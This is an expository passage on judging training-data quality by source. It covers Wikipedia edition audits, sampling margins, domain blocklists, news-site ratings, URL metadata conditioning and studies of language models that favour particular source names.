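The label "Wikipedia" covers editions whose average quality differs widely, so a developer can divide the source into more uniform groups before judging single articles. Suppose 90% of all articles are in large editions, where 95% are acceptable, and 10% are in small editions, where 40% are. Overall, 89.5% are acceptable, so accepting everything looks safe. Suppose also that a handful of prolific accounts wrote half of the articles in the small editions, and that 5% of their articles are acceptable, compared with 75% of the rest.

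| What the developer does with the small editions | Correct decisions there | Acceptable articles kept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 40% | 100% |
| Rejects these editions | 60% | 0% |
| Rejects only the prolific accounts | 85% | 94% |

The last rule still judges every article by its source, but the source is now the account that created the article, which Wikipedia's public edit history records. In the Scots edition, selecting by one account would have picked out about a third of the articles, including any good ones written from that account.

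Finer groups are useful as long as their averages differ, meaning the intraclass correlation is high, but each group needs its own audit. Kreutzer and colleagues report that checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, so checking 100 lines from each of 340 editions would take at most about 680 hours. Nobody could audit every account this way, but most accounts have written too little to matter.

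A more specific label can also be wrong. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 is Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian is Twi. In OSCAR, the text under the code for a kind of Albanian is in Alemannic, a group of German dialects. This happened because the Alemannic Wikipedia uses that code and the language-recognition software copied it.

### What a small sample can establish

If a speaker checks n random articles and finds a share p acceptable, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

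1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a sample of 100 articles and p near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many articles. The size of the edition barely affects the margin, so a sample of 100 gives about the same margin for Cebuano's six million articles as for the roughly 30,000 in Scots.

A small sample of articles can be enough to separate good editions from bad ones. Suppose a developer wants to keep editions in which 80% of articles are acceptable and reject those in which only 50% are. She has a speaker of the language read 30 random articles from each edition and keeps the edition if at least 20 are acceptable. An edition at 50% has a 5% chance of being kept, and one at 80% has a 3% chance of being rejected. Thirty articles would not reliably separate an edition at 80% from one at 70%, and even 100 from each would often leave it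 unclear which is better.

An even smaller sample can reveal a widespread fault. If a third of the articles are bad, the chance that ten random ones are all good is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. Any Scots speaker who had read ten random articles before August 2020 would almost certainly have come across the problem. If none of 100 random articles is acceptable, the share of acceptable articles in the whole edition is very probably below 3%.

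Filtering removed 29% of Wikipedia's non-English articles but only 12% of their text, because the removed articles were mostly short. A model learns from text, so a developer who wants to know what share of that text is good should sample articles with probability proportional to their length.

These calculations assume that the reader judges correctly. In a test on CCAligned, people who did not know the language agreed with proficient speakers on whether a line was correct 79% of the time. If such errors were random and equally common for good and bad lines, the observed share would be

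0.79 × p + 0.21 × (1 − p) = 0.21 + 0.58 × p

A perfect edition would appear 79% correct and a worthless one 21%. The developer could correct for this but would need about three times as many lines for the same precision. Random errors in preference labels also increase the amount of data needed.

Checking more lines does not help when the errors are consistent, because someone who knows no Scots may accept every article of English with odd spellings. Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no category for text that is in the right language but unnatural. Their method exposes computer code, boilerplate and text in the wrong language well, and an outsider can do much of that work, but recognising bad Scots requires a Scots speaker.

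### Machine translations that return as training data

Machine translation lets anyone do in an afternoon what took the Scots author years. In 2025, volunteers working on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that they estimated between 40% and 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The figures come from a few editors rather than an audit, but those editors are the people best placed to know.

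Large editions have the same problem but more people to deal with it. Early in 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported that editors had restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others cited unrelated material. In March the English edition banned articles written by language models, though it still allows machine translation from other editions. Both measures depend on volunteers who compare articles with their sources, and an edition with a dozen active users has hardly any volunteers to do this.

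Bad translations can then make later translations worse. A developer trains a translation system on the edition, contributors use the system to write more articles, and the next developer trains on those. None of these studies measured the whole cycle, but there is evidence for part of it. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of correct lines in their audit with the quality of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. The rank correlation was 0.44, so languages with cleaner data tended to get better translations.

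### When there is little other text

Translation quality correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66) than with how clean the data was. It correlated most strongly (0.73) with the product of the two, which estimates how many correct sentences a language has. This supports the main argument for keeping doubtful text, which is that Wikipedia is among the few public sources for some languages, and strict filtering may leave too little to train on.

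Kreutzer and colleagues saw this when they filtered CCAligned with a language-recognition model. The share of correct lines rose from 8% to 80% in Lingala and from 2% to 33% in Oromo. But the filter also removed half of the correct sentences in each language, and the corpora shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 in Lingala and 1,000 in Oromo.

The Wikipedia in Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, has only about 13,000 articles. Filtering removed 54% of them, and the score of a small model trained from scratch fell from 27% to 15%. When the researchers adapted XLM-R instead, filtering raised the score from 45% to 53%, though results varied so much between runs that the gain may be due to chance. A model already trained on other languages may need less text in a new one and so benefit more from clean text.

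Scarcity is a good reason to keep repetitive or clumsy text, which still contains real words and grammar, but not text that isn't in the language. A model trained on invented Scots learns errors that Scots speakers will have to correct. Kreutzer and colleagues advise against releasing datasets with almost no text in the stated language, and suggest publishing a quality score for each language in other datasets. A developer can also start by removing text from the worst accounts and templates, which loses little good text, and then have speakers review the rest. After the Scots affair, the director of the Scots Language Centre wanted to build on the edition rather than abandon it, and its 34,000 remaining articles are still online.

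## Rating whole websites

Developers judge many websites by address alone, because a web archive contains millions of sites and nobody can sample each one the way a Scots speaker could read thirty articles from the Scots Wikipedia. They discard every page from a blocklisted site, or label every news article with its site's reliability rating. They can also show the model each page's address during training and let it learn what the address implies.

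### Blocklists

The developers of RefinedWeb wanted to remove adult and fraudulent pages before spending much computation on them. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe a filter that uses only the address:

1. Discard the page if its domain is on a list of about 4.6 million. A French university publishes the list, and nearly 99% of the entries are adult sites.
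2. Discard the page if its address contains an unmistakable word, or at least two suspicious ones. A single "webcam" is not enough.

They avoided judging the text itself because other developers' content filters had removed too much. Classifiers had discarded a lot of writing by minorities, and lists of banned words had excluded medical and legal pages.

Source-level labels work well for adult sites because nearly all of a site's pages are of the same kind. But the list also contained ordinary sites. When Penedo and colleagues tried it on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They inspected every site with more than 4,000 matches and found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, yet they accounted for a significant portion of the pages removed.

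An error rate per site would have hidden this problem. With 100 wrong entries in 4.6 million, a check of 1,000 random entries would have about a 2% chance of finding even one. Checking random removed pages would have worked far better. If the wrong entries accounted for a tenth of those pages, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrongly removed page 96% of the time. Penedo and colleagues removed the wrongly listed domains they found, but their inspection would have missed one with 3,000 matches.

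A blogging platform puts thousands of unrelated authors under one domain. If it has 50,000 pages and 1,000 of them are adult, blocking the domain discards 49,000 acceptable pages. Blocking only the blogs with adult pages would discard far fewer acceptable pages, just as rejecting a few prolific accounts is better than rejecting a whole Wikipedia edition.

A classifier could keep the good pages, but it would have to process all 832 million, while checking an address against the blocklist takes very little computation. One compromise is to run the classifier only on pages that the blocklist matches, which would take less than 1% of the work. This would keep many good pages from listed sites, though the classifier would also make mistakes.

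A blocklist would miss bad pages on sites it doesn't list. FineWeb, the source of FineWeb-Edu, uses a blocklist to remove adult sites, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) warns that a significant number of documents that could be considered toxic or harmful remain in the dataset.

One wrong entry in a shared list can also remove a site from several datasets. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), for example, filtered web pages with tags based on the same university's lists. But developers sometimes leave out sites for reasons other than quality. RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia, GitHub and Reddit because its developers expected users to combine it with existing collections that already contain them.

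### Ratings of news sites

News sites are harder to sort because one site can publish both careful reporting and nonsense. Several organisations rate them for accuracy, bias or transparency. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers estimated missing ratings and combined five of the sets into a score from 0 to 1, leaving out one that they could not republish. Reuters scored 1.00, the *Chicago Tribune* 0.87, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

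The experts agreed more on how sites ranked than on where to separate reliable sites from unreliable ones. A common threshold is 0.60, with sites below it considered unreliable. Of the sites one group of fact-checkers rated, 80% fell below that threshold, compared with 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two rated different sites. Experts could also disagree widely about the same site. Common Dreams got 0.03 from the fact-checkers and 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check.

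Even if all the experts agreed, their ratings would not measure how much the articles on a site vary. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that rating a domain assumes all its articles are of equal quality, which is "rarely (and perhaps never) the case". For instance, low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press reports.

This matters less when researchers compare large groups of links. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* uses domain ratings to compare what people post on seven social media platforms. But other researchers use the ratings as labels for single articles. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) does so because rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is difficult, though it notes that labels for each article would be preferable.

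A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise the site. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), using a large news collection in which every article carried its site's label. They trained a simple classifier and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and ran three tests in which guessing would score 50%. In the first, articles from the same sites appeared in both the training and test sets. In the second, the sites also overlapped, but the researchers had shuffled the labels among them, so the labels no longer indicated reliability. In the third, the test articles came from sites that were not in the training set.

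| Detector and what it read | Familiar sites | Familiar sites, shuffled labels | Unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, headline | 77.5% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.2% | 74.4% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9% | 95.0% | 80.4% |

With shuffled labels, a detector can succeed only by recognising the site and remembering its label. RoBERTa did this so well that its 96.9% accuracy with the real labels is no evidence that it could recognise unreliable reporting. Its accuracy on unseen sites ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites the researchers held out. It did better on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. Its correct answers were often about sport and its mistakes about politics, where a detector would be most useful.

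The 80.4% is also hard to interpret, because the test still used site labels as the right answers. One article labelled unreliable was an accurate *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. Suppose 40% of the articles on unreliable sites are misleading and 2% of those on reliable sites are. A perfect detector of misleading articles would match the site label on 40% of the first group and 98% of the second. With equal numbers of each, it would score 69%, far below a detector that had memorised the site labels.

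Good sites also publish misleading articles. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study of links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in 2021. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that factual but sceptical stories that nobody had flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the posts flagged by fact-checkers. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that the unflagged stories were less persuasive but reached many more people. One of these stories, in the *Chicago Tribune*, was about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination.

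The factor of 46 does not apply to training data, because it depends on how many people saw each story, and a training set may contain a popular story only once. But the example does show that both kinds of grading can miss a misleading story. The *Tribune* has a high rating, and a fact-checker who read only this story might find nothing false in it. The misleading impression comes from reporting rare deaths without mentioning the millions of uneventful vaccinations, so a model could learn it from articles that are all accurate.

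A site's owner and content can also change after someone rates it, so a rating needs a date, and developers should check it against recent pages. Lin and colleagues suggest recalculating their scores regularly to spot sites in decline, but *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) still uses the 2023 scores as the right answers for its detector.

### Giving the model the address

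A model given each page's web address can learn what pages from that site are like, whereas a rating reduces the site to one number that somebody chose. OpenChat's student learned in a similar way from tags that named the source of each answer. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training. The model used the name to help predict the page but did not have to predict the name. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. Skipping this step lowered the average score from 56.7 to 50.3.

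They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline and averaged their scores on ten tasks.

| Text before each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| The ending of the site's name, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| The site's name | 56.7 |
| A random code for each site | 56.7 |
| The page's full address | 56.8 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

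A model trained without web addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The gain from including addresses is only one point and comes from single training runs, but addresses also helped with two other datasets and in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

The row for random codes is the most informative because the codes hide the sites' names. A model therefore cannot use information from elsewhere about a site's reputation, yet the codes worked equally well. The benefit came from showing which pages belonged together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give useful groups more weight or simply organise what it learns better.

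Site names are useful after training, when a user wants a particular kind of answer. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7 when given no address, 60.9 when given the address of a trivia site and 53.6 when given that of a 4chan message board. Because training had included both kinds of page, the user could choose which the model imitated, whereas using a blocklist would have fixed that choice permanently.

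Other teams have found that the benefit depends on the prompt. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. When five worked examples came before each question, the model trained with full addresses averaged 47.8, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers left addresses off 10% of pages throughout training. When they copied Gao and colleagues' schedule instead, they found no gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

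An experiment with artificial languages suggests why longer prompts help. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated texts from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training texts came with labels that revealed some or all of the choices. The researchers then gave the models the start of unlabeled texts and measured how often the models completed them grammatically.

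| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model that often sees the label in training has less need to learn to recognise the grammar from a few tokens, so it performs poorly when given a short prompt without the label. With a longer prompt it can work out the grammar, and it does about as well as a model trained without labels, or slightly better. Similarly, a model trained with web addresses may be worse at identifying the kind of page from its opening sentence.

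An address also combines several kinds of information. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, split addresses into parts and compared them with quality scores for single pages. The average was 46.7 with neither, 47.2 with the site's name alone, 46.9 with only the rest of the address and 47.7 with the full address. A detailed quality score for each page gave 47.3, about the same as the site's name, but rounding those scores to three levels removed the benefit. Combining the full address with the detailed score brought no lasting gain.

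Sometimes a page's web address helps because a question has different right answers in different places. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models on news with information about where it came from. Including that information during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only when the model answered questions. Most of the useful information probably came from the web address, which can reveal both the country and the outlet. This can help even when the outlets are equally reliable.

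### When a model learns to trust a name

A model that sees source names can also commit the ecological fallacy. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve language models items with the same content but different source names, and several consistently favoured some names. The preferences were partly sensible, since the name of a leading medical journal won 96% of comparisons between health papers but only 19% between computer vision papers. But in a test with real news stories, the source influenced the models' choices more than the content did, and telling them to disregard the source had little effect.

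In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues studied twelve models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which the better item met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it avoided, the typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 19% of the time when both sources were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the favoured source and the worse one from the avoided source.

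Part of this may be reasonable guessing. If a listing omits the price, a shop's reputation for low prices is evidence of what the product costs. Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same suitable price to both products in a pair. The share of choices that went to the favoured shop's product fell from 87.6% to 59.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, but only from 96.4% to 93.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. By Kelley's formula, a source should matter less as the item itself becomes better known, but adding the price hardly reduced the shop's influence on Qwen.

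To test whether training can create such a preference, the researchers invented three pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, so that the models could not already prefer one to the other. They replaced the shop names on real products with the invented ones. They then used DPO to train three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. In every pair, the chosen answer picked the product that better met the buyer's requirements. The researchers varied only how often the better product carried the first shop's name. After training, the models chose between products that met the requirements equally well.

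| Training pairs in which the first shop had the better product | First shop chosen between equal products |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 24–29% |

Every label in this experiment was correct for its own pair of products. The models still learned a rule about the source, because the shop's name predicted the label in four out of five pairs, and they applied that rule where the products gave no reason to prefer either shop. Checking each training pair would not have revealed the problem, because the problem was how often the shop's name and the better product appeared together.

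Balancing the data also reduced the models' preference for a real shop. Before training, all three models preferred Amazon to eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, choosing it in 54% to 63% of comparisons between equal products. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%.

A developer who balances the data by deleting pairs can lose much of it. If one shop has the better product in 4,000 of 5,000 pairs, she would have to delete 3,000 of those 4,000 to leave 1,000 on each side. She could keep every pair by assigning the names at random, as Song and colleagues did with their invented shops, but then the model could not learn real differences between shops, such as which one delivers on time.
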